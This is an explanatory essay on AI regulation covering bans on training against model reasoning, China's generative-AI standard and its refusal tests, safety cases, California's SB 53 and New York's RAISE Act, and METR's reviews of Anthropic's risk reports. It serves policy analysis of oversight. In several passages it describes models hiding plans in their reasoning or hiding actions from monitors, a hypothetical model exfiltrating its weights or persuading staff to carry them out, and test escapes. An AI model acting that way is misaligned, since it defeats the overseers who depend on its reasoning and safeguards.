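An outcome requirement would be hard to enforce here. A regulator could demand that a model's written reasoning reveal any plan to misbehave, but a model that had learned to hide its plans would look exactly like one that had none. A ban on the training method avoids this problem because an auditor could check compliance by comparing the code that calculates rewards with the training records. The ban protects the written reasoning as evidence that evaluators will need later, much as a rule against odometer tampering protects car buyers, but it doesn't make the model any safer by itself.

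Such a ban could still fail in the usual ways. A developer might leave the reasoning alone but train heavily on the final answers, and the habit of leaving things out of the answers could spread to the reasoning. The developer could also train a new model to imitate an older one whose reasoning it had already penalised. Obsolescence is the more serious threat. If developers switch to models that do most of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of words, they could obey the ban and leave evaluators with little of it to read. A drafter could extend the ban to such designs, but that would restrict how people build AI much more and could have serious drawbacks.

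### A statutory list of dangerous traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that Sanders unveiled on 23 September 2026, would outlaw each item on a list of warning signs. It would also pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place (Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026). Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes prison terms of up to 20 years for people who violate the pauses and prohibitions, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

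According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the bill defines a precursor characteristic as any that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of them. They include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the capacity to get around restrictions to hack into computers. A ban on a capability specifies a result, not a method, but this one shares the main weakness of a fixed method because legislators would be choosing particular features as signs of danger and writing them into a statute that is hard to change.

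Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the list covers AI that people already use. The sponsors said in September that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. The objection is right about the wording, but its force depends on what the sponsors want. They also propose to pause advanced development, so they may be willing to outlaw some existing models. If they mean to stop only future superintelligence, the list is badly drafted, because a prosecutor could use it against a company whose product nobody considers superintelligent. The magazine notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

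The wording is also vague where it most needs a number. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Reason points out that people could argue about whether doubling counts as "greatly". The word "automate" has no threshold, and researchers have used software to automate parts of neural network design for about a decade. A developer might also escape the list by dividing the work among several systems. One could propose experiments, another write the code and a third analyse the results, and the developer could argue that none automates research by itself.

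Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The narrower scope should help, but the full bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, so the new bill would have to specify how much of the work people must still do.

### Which methods are ready to become rules

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments establish "consensus safeguards today" and strengthen them as AI's capabilities evolve. OpenAI has a commercial interest in which safeguards governments choose, because a law requiring what it already does would cost its rivals more than it would cost OpenAI. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company calls its own guidelines "initial" and expects them to change, but it also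 argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

A method doesn't have to be final to be worth requiring, but people should understand why it works and what would make it fail. Disconnecting a computer meets that standard fairly well, because engineers have isolated sensitive networks for decades and know many of the ways isolation fails. A central halt is new for AI, but a drill can show whether it works.

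The evidence that developers should not train against a model's reasoning is only a few years old. The main reason to ban the practice anyway is that an unnecessary ban would be easier to correct than the loss of informative reasoning. A government can repeal the ban, and developers will have lost one training technique for a while. But if training makes the reasoning uninformative, nobody knows how to restore it reliably, and evaluators may not notice the change.

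A requirement to use one particular training technique to make models safe is much less ready to be adopted. Developers can't yet explain why a technique makes a model refuse in one situation and comply in another, and the best technique may change within a year. An inspector could confirm that a developer had used the required technique, and the developer could point to that record after an accident, but neither would know whether the technique had made the model safe.

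## A worked example from China's standard for generative AI

China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It specifies both results that a model must achieve and methods that its provider must use, and many requirements of each kind are numerical. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published a full English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

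### A recommended standard behind a compulsory filing

The T in GB/T marks a recommended national standard, and PAI Platform's *China GB/T45654-2025 (Generative AI Security Standard)* classifies this one as recommended. A company doesn't break the law just by missing one of the standard's numerical requirements. The legal force comes from a 2023 regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Measures require providers to file with the authorities if their services can influence public opinion or mobilise people, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

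The standard was written partly to support this filing work, so a provider that wants to file has a strong reason to meet it. In this way it resembles a listed way to comply. But meeting the standard doesn't guarantee a successful filing, and the standard gives no procedure for showing that another approach is as good.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, reported that 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing by 31 October 2026 (*关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). Another 955 applications, which call models that had already completed filing, had registered with local offices. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 filed services at the end of 2025.

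Some of the companies that have to take the test helped write it. The drafting organisations include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, as well as universities and state bodies.

### Thirty-one risks in one list

An appendix to the standard lists 31 risks. Eight are classed as violations of socialist core values, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image, as well as promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including harm to their health, privacy or reputation. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply to sensitive uses such as medical information and automatic control. None of the 31 risks involves an AI system acting against the wishes of the people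 running it.

CSET had already noticed the mixture of widely recognised harms and political content in the standard's 2024 predecessor, which it translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Part of the list is political censorship. A reader can reject that aim and still learn from the design, because the arithmetic of a refusal test is the same whether the questions concern separatism or nerve agents. However, the mixture makes a score harder to interpret, since it combines a model's results on political content with its results on harms to people.

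These are the main numerical rules, plus one important method that has no number:

| Requirement | Form | Place in the standard |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of sampled outputs contain none of the 31 risks | Outcome | Main text |
| The model refuses at least 95% of questions it should refuse | Outcome | Reference appendix |
| The model refuses at most 5% of questions it should answer | Outcome | Reference appendix |
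| The provider rejects any data source with more than 5% prohibited content | Method | Main text |
| The provider separates the training environment from the one that serves users | Method | Main text |
| The provider keeps a list of at least 10,000 keywords | Method | Reference appendix |

The 90 percent rule has all three of Hemenway's parts (a quality, a number and a test), although the list of risks and the test procedure are in appendices marked "for reference". The main text sets no number for refusals. It requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to draw out illegal or harmful content, and to answer all others.

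### What a 90 percent average can hide

To test the 90 percent rule, a provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them at random and read the answers to look for any of the 31 risks. They also use software, such as a keyword search, to check the answers to at least 1,000 questions. The model has to reach 90 percent on both checks. The rule covers the model's output before any separate filter changes it.

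The limit of 100 bad answers in 1,000 is less lax than it sounds, because the questions are presumably meant to provoke bad answers, so ordinary users would see far fewer. A bigger weakness is that the score averages over very different harms. The bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 questions, and the provider decides how to distribute the other 870.

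In a bank of 2,000 questions, the seven violations of people's rights could therefore account for as few as 140, or 7 percent. A model that answered all 140 badly and the rest acceptably would score about 93 percent and pass. A minimum score for each risk would prevent this, though measuring those scores reliably would take many more than 20 questions per risk.

### Why there are two refusal rates

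A model that refused everything would do well on two of the three output tests. It would refuse all the questions it should refuse, where the minimum is 95 percent, and its refusals would presumably contain none of the listed risks. But it would fail the third test, because it would also refuse all the questions it should answer, where the maximum is 5 percent. To pass all three, a model has to distinguish the two kinds of question, because refusing at random would produce about the same refusal rate for both.

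The questions the model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, among other topics, with at least 20 questions on each. A cautious developer would probably prefer its model not to answer questions on many of these topics, but a filter that blocked every mention of them would fail the test.

The same pair of requirements would suit a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. A regulator could require the model to refuse at least 95 percent of questions about making a pathogen more dangerous, but no more than 5 percent of the questions a nurse or biology student might ask.

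The second refusal rate measures only whether the model answers, not whether the answer is true or useful. A model that responded to a history question with a few lines of official doctrine would count as having answered it. The difficulty of the test also depends on how similar the two question banks are. If one asks how to organise a violent separatist group and the other asks when the Qing dynasty ended, a crude keyword filter might pass. The provider of a specialised model can also leave out topics outside the model's field, but must then include them among the questions the model should refuse.

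### The required methods

Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, the provider must sample it. If more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or harmful, the provider may not collect from that source. The provider must sample the data again after collection, then filter all of it before training. The appendix also requires people to read at least 4,000 items of the training data, and at least 96 percent of those items must be clean.

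These rules prescribe methods, even though they contain percentages, because they apply to the training data and not the model's behaviour. The 5 percent limit applies to each source separately, whatever its size. A provider would have to reject a site with 10,000 pages if 600 of them (6 percent) were prohibited, but could accept a site with ten million pages if 400,000 (4 percent) were prohibited, and would then rely on the filter to remove them.

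The keyword list needs at least 200 entries for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination, and the provider must update it at least once a week. An inspector can count the entries in seconds, but a provider could reach 10,000 by adding thousands of spelling variants. Some variants would be useful, since people misspell words to get past filters, but many would not.

The separation rule is sounder. It requires providers to keep the environment where they train a model separate from the one where users access it, to prevent data leaks and improper access. Providers can use different machines or software barriers such as separate virtual networks. An inspector can check compliance without prompting the model, as with a ban on internet access during training.

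Under the appendix, assessors judge each item separately, so good results don't make up for a missing method. A provider whose model refused every dangerous question would still fail the item on separation if nothing kept the two environments apart.

### Passing by luck

For each refusal test, assessors draw at least 300 questions from a bank of at least 500. With 300 questions, a 95 percent requirement means at least 285 refusals, which leaves room for 15 failures. Suppose a model's true refusal rate is 93 percent. If the questions come from a large pool, the chance that it fails on no more than 15 of them is

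Σ (k = 0 to 15) C(300, k) × 0.07^k × 0.93^(300 − k) ≈ 0.103

where C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 300. The model fails on 21 questions on average, so it should not pass, but it does about one time in ten. If the provider can make five independent attempts, each with a fresh set of questions, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − (1 − 0.103)^5, or about 42 percent. The standard sets no limit on attempts.

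Luck matters less if every draw comes from the same bank of 500 questions, of which the model refuses exactly 465. Each draw of 300 then covers most of the bank, so the chance of passing falls to about 2.6 percent for one attempt and 12 percent for five.

The test also fails some models that meet the required refusal rate. If the questions come from a large pool, a model whose true refusal rate is 95 percent passes only a little more than half the time. It would need a true rate of nearly 97 percent to have a 95 percent chance of passing. Using 3,000 questions would largely solve both problems, since the model that refuses 93 percent would then almost never pass. People have to grade the responses, but they can quickly tell a refusal from an answer.

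Requiring both refusal rates makes a model less likely to pass by luck. A model that missed each limit by two points, refusing 93 percent of the first bank's questions and 7 percent of the second's, would pass both tests about one time in 100.

### Providers who write their own questions

A larger sample would not help if the questions were a poor guide, and the provider builds all the question banks. Section 5.1 of the standard also suggests that providers keep a bank of risky test questions, use it to optimise the model, and then test again. It makes sense to fix the faults that a test reveals, but a model's answer to a question it was trained on is weak evidence of how it would handle a new one. The standard gives this training bank a different name from the banks in the appendix, but it doesn't require different questions.

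Suppose a model refuses 85 percent of dangerous questions it has never seen. Its developer trains it on 400 of the 500 questions in the refusal bank until it refuses 99 percent of those. Even if the training does nothing for new questions, the model will now refuse about 396 of the 400 and 85 of the other 100. That is 96.2 percent of the bank, so the model will usually pass.

Providers must update the question banks at least once a month, but the standard sets no minimum number of new questions. Questions the provider has never seen would be a much better check. In 2024 the regulator tested models itself, on topics including politics and President Xi Jinping, according to a Financial Times report that Euronews (2024) summarised. If officials still do this, a provider that has trained its model only on its own bank risks failing their tests.

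Companies had more to prepare at that time. A July 2024 Wall Street Journal article, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, reported that they needed 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test for safe answers, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer.

In December 2025 the Journal reported that preparing for the test was daunting enough to have created a "cottage industry" of specialised agencies that help AI companies pass. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025) quotes the passage, which compares this to preparing for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The Journal's sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter. (The headline on 9to5Mac's own article runs two tests together, since the bank of 2,000 questions is for the 90 percent rule and the refusal tests have their own banks.)

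An agency could help a small company, for example by finding dangerous questions it had overlooked. It could also sell lists of questions that officials had asked before. Scores would then rise without much improvement in safety, just as scores in Texarkana rose without the pupils learning more.

### Why the score is not a failure rate

How often a model fails in ordinary use depends on what people ask and how often they try, so it can't be calculated from the model's refusal rate on a question bank alone. Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of dangerous questions, both in the bank and in use, and receives a million requests a day, of which one in 1,000 is dangerous. It fails 50 times a day, or on 0.005 percent of all requests. But someone who makes 20 independent attempts at a dangerous request has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answered.

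The 95 percent figure applies only to questions like those in the bank. Real users write in slang, attach pictures and approach a subject gradually over a long conversation. The banks must cover every language the service supports, but the standard sets no minimum number of questions per language, so a provider could include a handful in English and write the rest in Chinese.

One of the standard's required methods makes repeated attempts at misuse harder. Providers must check what users type and publish a rule for acting against those who repeatedly enter illegal or harmful content, for example by suspending their service. The standard lets each provider set its own limit for when to act.

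### Behaviour and enforcement outside the test

Chinese chatbots seem safer than American ones in some respects. The Journal's article *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025) cites outside researchers who found that Chinese chatbots often produce less violence and pornography and are less likely to steer people towards self-harm. But Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the Journal that they can be easier to jailbreak than American chatbots when people question them in English.

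The political controls appear to be strong in Chinese. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, testers put the same questions in simplified Chinese to three chatbots, including Baidu's and Alibaba's, from accounts with their location set to New York. All three kept strictly to the government's position. The contrast with English resembles the gap in GPT-4's safeguards in 2023, although those were strongest in English. The contrast doesn't prove that the official test caused the difference, since the companies' training data and filters are probably strongest in Chinese anyway.

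Woo also reports that when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers, much of the censorship vanished, and they concluded that much of it happens after training. This is a little surprising, because the 90 percent rule applies to the model's own output, but a model can answer freely on a few banned subjects and still give clean answers to 90 percent of a bank that covers 31 risks. Companies may also have released versions that differ from the ones they filed. In either case, anyone who downloads a model can run it without the filters the provider uses in its own service.

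The regulator's published enforcement cases concern missing procedures, not low scores. Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) describes a company in Jiangsu that ran two websites that sent users' questions to several models. The company had not carried out the required safety assessment, so local officials warned it and ordered it to correct the problem. In another case, officials took down a small app within WeChat whose operator had neither labelled AI-generated content nor met the assessment requirement. In both cases, officials cited binding regulations, not GB/T 45654.

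A broader campaign began in April 2026. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reported that officials planned to check large models' registration, safety review and training data. By early July they had acted against more than 14,000 AI products, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). That total doesn't separate products that skipped filing from those with weak safeguards, so it is poor evidence of whether the numerical limits work.

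CSET considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release new models. Officials can easily see whether a service displays its filing number, but checking whether its model still refuses 95 percent of dangerous questions after an update requires retesting, which the standard leaves to the provider.

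## Requiring risk management and a reasoned safety case

China's standard sets both scores for providers to reach and methods for them to use. A management-based requirement makes a firm find its own risks, write a plan for dealing with them and follow that plan, without specifying scores or methods.

Coglianese and Lazer distinguish forms of regulation by the stage at which government intervenes. Management-based requirements apply to a firm's planning, prescriptive specifications to its production, and performance specifications to its output. Coglianese and Lazer think management-based requirements make most sense where firms differ too much for one method to suit them all and the regulator can't cheaply measure the result.

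Food processing meets both conditions. A juice maker and a fish smoker face different contaminants, and no inspector can test every bottle and fillet. US rules therefore require many processors to follow a procedure called HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points). Each processor lists where contaminants could get in, picks the steps where it can stop them, sets a limit for each step, such as a temperature, and keeps records for inspectors.

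Coglianese and Lazer add that a firm's motives matter. A food company loses customers if its food poisons them, so it has a reason to plan seriously. A firm whose failures mostly hurt people who aren't its customers may write a plan that only looks good, so the regulator has to watch it more closely.

### Why AI might suit it

Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails*, compare both prescriptive and performance specifications to barriers along a road, which help only if the builder knows where the road goes. They compare requirements to manage risk to a leash, which leaves a dog room to explore but needs somebody to hold it. One of their examples is a ban on using race as a variable in an AI system. A system that has no data on race can still discriminate by postcode, and the ban might stop its developer from checking for that. A duty to look for discrimination and deal with it would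 also cover discrimination by postcode.

They would have firms document what a system is for and how it could fail, and might also require adversarial testing and outside audits. A system with a bad record would need closer oversight, such as more frequent monitoring or a regulator's approval of the firm's plan. They suggest that this could have helped in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark road. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't classify her correctly. An outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night, though it is easy to identify the missing test in hindsight.

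Their argument is strongest for AI as a whole, which ranges from film recommendations to cancer screening. It is weaker for frontier models, because only a handful of companies build them, by broadly similar methods, whereas food processing involves thousands of dissimilar factories. Frontier AI does resemble food processing in that regulators have no easy way to measure the result.

The condition about motives is the hardest to meet, because a developer would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. By Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning, frontier AI may suit a management-based requirement but still need a regulator to check the plans closely.

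### What planning rules have achieved

By the 1990s, 14 American states had laws that made factories study how to use or release fewer toxic chemicals. The factories had to write a plan, but most of the laws didn't make them carry it out. Lori Bennear, an environmental economist, compared about 31,000 plants in states with and without such laws. In 2007 she reported that the laws had reduced releases by nearly 30 percent, though the effect seemed to fade after about six years. Perhaps managers found some cheap improvements when they were made to look, and then ran out of them. The plants reported their own releases, and the totals were in pounds, with no adjustment for how toxic each chemical was.

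Coglianese and Crum cite this study along with one that found fewer food-borne illnesses after the introduction of HACCP. Researchers could detect both effects because factories release chemicals every day and people often fall ill from food. But the case for management-based requirements is strongest where nobody can count the outcome, and the evidence there is much thinner.

In the US, for example, pipeline operators already had to run safety management programmes when the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people in 2010, and offshore oil operators have had to run them since. Major accidents in both industries are too rare to show whether the rules work. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* concludes that claims about the merits of different forms of regulation are too often anecdotal, and that systematic research is lacking. It recommends collecting data on near misses, which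 are more common. It warns that near misses may not track major accidents closely enough to support an enforceable limit, but suggests they could still help a regulator see whether its rules are having any effect. AI developers could also report near misses, such as a model escaping its test environment without doing harm.

The committee also stressed that regulators must be able to enforce these rules through audits and field inspections. A gas pipeline explosion in San Bruno, California, shows what can happen otherwise. Pacific Gas and Electric had the programme that the rules required, but its records described one stretch of pipe as seamless when it had a badly welded seam, so the company didn't inspect it in a way that would have found the fault. The pipe burst in September 2010, killing eight people. In 2016, a jury convicted the company of breaking pipeline safety rules, including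 rules about assessing its own risks. So a government can enforce a management-based requirement in court, but here the conviction came six years after the explosion.

### How a safety case works

A regulator can also make a firm justify its plan. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a developer wants its staff to use a new model for a year and worries that the model might copy its own weights to an outside computer.

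The developer starts with a precise, testable claim that the model can't send out a complete copy of its weights within the year. The argument is that the weights fill 2 terabytes and the network lets at most 1 gigabyte a day leave the computers that hold them, so a full copy would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. The evidence is the network settings, the traffic logs, and a trial in which engineers tried to exceed the limit and failed.

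Someone who didn't write the case then challenges it. If the model could compress the weights to a quarter of their size, copying them would take 500 days, which is still too long. At a tenth of their size, it would take 200 days, and the argument would fail. The challenger might also ask whether the model helps to write the software that enforces the limit, or whether it could persuade an employee to carry the weights out on a disk. The developer has to answer these points, change the safeguards or make a narrower claim.

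A safety case can contain tests and numbers, as this one does, but the firm proposes what should count as evidence and the regulator decides whether that evidence is convincing. Under a performance specification, the regulator chooses the test beforehand.

Britain's nuclear industry already prepared safety cases, but they became much more common after the Piper Alpha disaster. On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on the North Sea platform started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The resulting leak exploded, and 167 people died. The platform had a permit system meant to prevent this mistake, but people routinely failed to follow it properly.

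Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every offshore operator submit a safety case. Regulations in 1992 required each operator to show that it had identified the major hazards and reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable. An operator could not run an installation until the regulator had accepted its case. Britain soon required safety cases for railways as well, and its armed forces began to require them for equipment.

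### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The danger came from design decisions made decades earlier, and a safety case finished in 2005 should have identified it.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left about 40 percent of the hazards marked "open" and about 30 percent "unclassified", while giving its customer the impression that the work was complete. The Ministry of Defence team accepted the safety case, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported it without having read BAE's reports. Everyone had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so writing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise.

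This failure differs a little from gaming a test, because BAE's documents contained the warning. Anyone who counted the open hazards could have seen that the work was unfinished, but the documents had no reader who wanted to find something wrong. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them much shorter. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects more fundamentally that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would rather have them try to show that it is dangerous. A good challenger does that, so the quality of a safety case depends heavily on who gets to challenge it and what happens when they succeed.

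### State laws built on the developer's own plan

Before adopting SB 53, California considered a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in a way to shut down their models and would have created new liability for harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes SB 53 as a lighter and more flexible framework, with requirements that companies can fill in as they establish good practices.

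SB 53 requires each large developer to write, carry out and publish a "frontier AI framework", according to the legislative digest on CalMatters. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York's RAISE Act, whose enforcement begins in January 2027, requires the same contents. The developer must say how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. It must also follow its framework, and the state attorney general can seek a fine if it doesn't.

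Neither law specifies where a threshold should be. One developer could promise extra safeguards once a model noticeably helps a novice make a biological weapon, another could wait until a model can plan the whole project, and both would comply. The fines are also small. California caps them at $1 million per violation. A developer counts as large only if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, so a fine for one violation would be less than 0.2 percent of its yearly revenue.

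Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check whether developers are following their frameworks, and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This seems right, although developers must send the state regular summaries of some risk assessments, which Brookings sees as part of a continuous feedback loop. New York has added a dedicated office, paid for by the developers, that can write further reporting rules. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further by requiring yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028.

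Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defend the approach mainly as a way to learn. If a government acts too early, it may lock in rules that don't work, and if it waits, people may be hurt. SB 53 makes companies disclose the evidence behind their practices, so that later laws can be better. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from Bommasani and colleagues, whose report shaped the law. Singer and his co-authors accept that SB 53 should not be the last word and that California needs better means of checking what companies tell it. (One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI.)

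### The clause New York dropped

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is quite different from a duty to plan (Willkie, *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements*, 2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) confirms that the final law omits this rule and describes most of the other changes.

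| | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Harm that counts | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Same as amended RAISE |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Highest fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
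| Highest fine, later violations | $30 million | $3 million | $1 million |

The clause disappeared in a general rewrite. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace the whole bill with text almost identical to SB 53, which has no such clause. Legislators won back some provisions, including the 72-hour deadline, but not this one. The immediate reason for dropping it therefore seems to have been to match California, not a finding that it was unworkable. Route Fifty adds that powerful AI developers had already secured significant changes to the California bill.

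The clause stated an outcome, but by Hemenway's criteria, it lacked a number for "unreasonable" and a test, so a court might have had to settle both after a disaster. It was also unclear in practice whose judgement would count. MultiState describes the clause as a ban on models that the developer had determined to be too risky, which would have given developers a reason not to find their models too risky.

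Even so, the clause would have given developers something to prove in their required plans. Without it, a developer could report in a published assessment that its new model carries a serious risk of catastrophe and still release it without breaking either state's law, as long as the developer's own framework allowed the release.

### METR's challenge to Anthropic's case

Anthropic already publishes documents that resemble safety cases. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), appeared in October 2025 and concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released it with an internal review and one by METR.

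The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. The report includes a review by Claude, the company's own model.

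An argument with this many parts can be weaker than it looks. If the conclusion needed all eight claims to be true, and each independently had a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them were would be only about 66 percent. Anthropic's case does not need every claim to be true, because some back up others. If the company is wrong about misalignment, for example, its safeguards may still work. But these protections are only partly independent, since a model that could hide its aims from evaluators might also be able to hide its actions from monitors.

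METR's reviews show how an outsider can challenge such a document. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the risk had been low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report well short of what would be needed to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal version of the report.

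If safeguards were keeping the risk low, Anthropic could hope to keep it low by maintaining them, but an argument that relies on the models' limited ability will stop holding as they improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risks had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for speeding up AI research.

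In earlier reviews, too, a believable conclusion had weak support. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found that several subclaims needed more analysis and experiments to support them. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence nobody has before release. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February edition, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

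Writing the reports also revealed problems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters meant to block dangerous requests. Anthropic raised its rating for chemical and biological risks as a result. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other disclosures, including a case where agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. A regulator looking only at test scores probably wouldn't have learned about either problem.

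So the method works better here than it did for the Nimrod, because METR reads the documents and looks for flaws in them. METR's independence had limits, though. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but did neither. However, it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern, and METR could still publish its overall conclusions. But readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

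Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for this kind of auditing, because companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. METR's reviews support her on the science, since METR mostly found the evidence inconclusive. But they also show that a challenger can usefully find the weak steps in an argument before anyone knows how to fix them.

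The bigger gap is that a bad review has no required consequences. A British offshore operator could not run its platform unless its safety case convinced the regulator, whereas Anthropic could proceed despite METR's criticisms.

### Firms that set their own standard

A management-based requirement holds a firm to its own plan, so a firm can make compliance easier by promising less. Anthropic's scaling policy, its plan for matching safeguards to its models' abilities, used to commit the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if it paused while others went ahead, less careful developers would set the pace, and that it could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards without the rest of the industry.

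*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a public exchange about this between Nathan Calvin, who works on AI safety policy, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also argued more broadly that a company at the frontier can raise standards across the industry, and he pointed to sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including adopting strong safeguards against biological misuse and supporting SB 53. He said the company had argued for a stronger version of that law than California passed.

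A commitment that a company can withdraw when keeping it hurts its business gives the public little protection, even if the company made it sincerely. Anthropic may well be right that a lone pause would achieve little, but that is also a good argument for putting the condition into law. A statutory bar on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk would bind Anthropic's competitors too, which would remove most of its reason for dropping the promise. New York's deleted clause would have partly done this.

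The state laws make such changes visible but don't prevent them. Under RAISE, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company can also keep its most demanding promises out of the legal document. Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", which he says has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defended this on grounds of flexibility as well. The choice is understandable, because a developer that promises more in its framework can be fined for more breaches. New York's legislators tried to limit vague frameworks by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, whereas California had asked how they "approach" risks.

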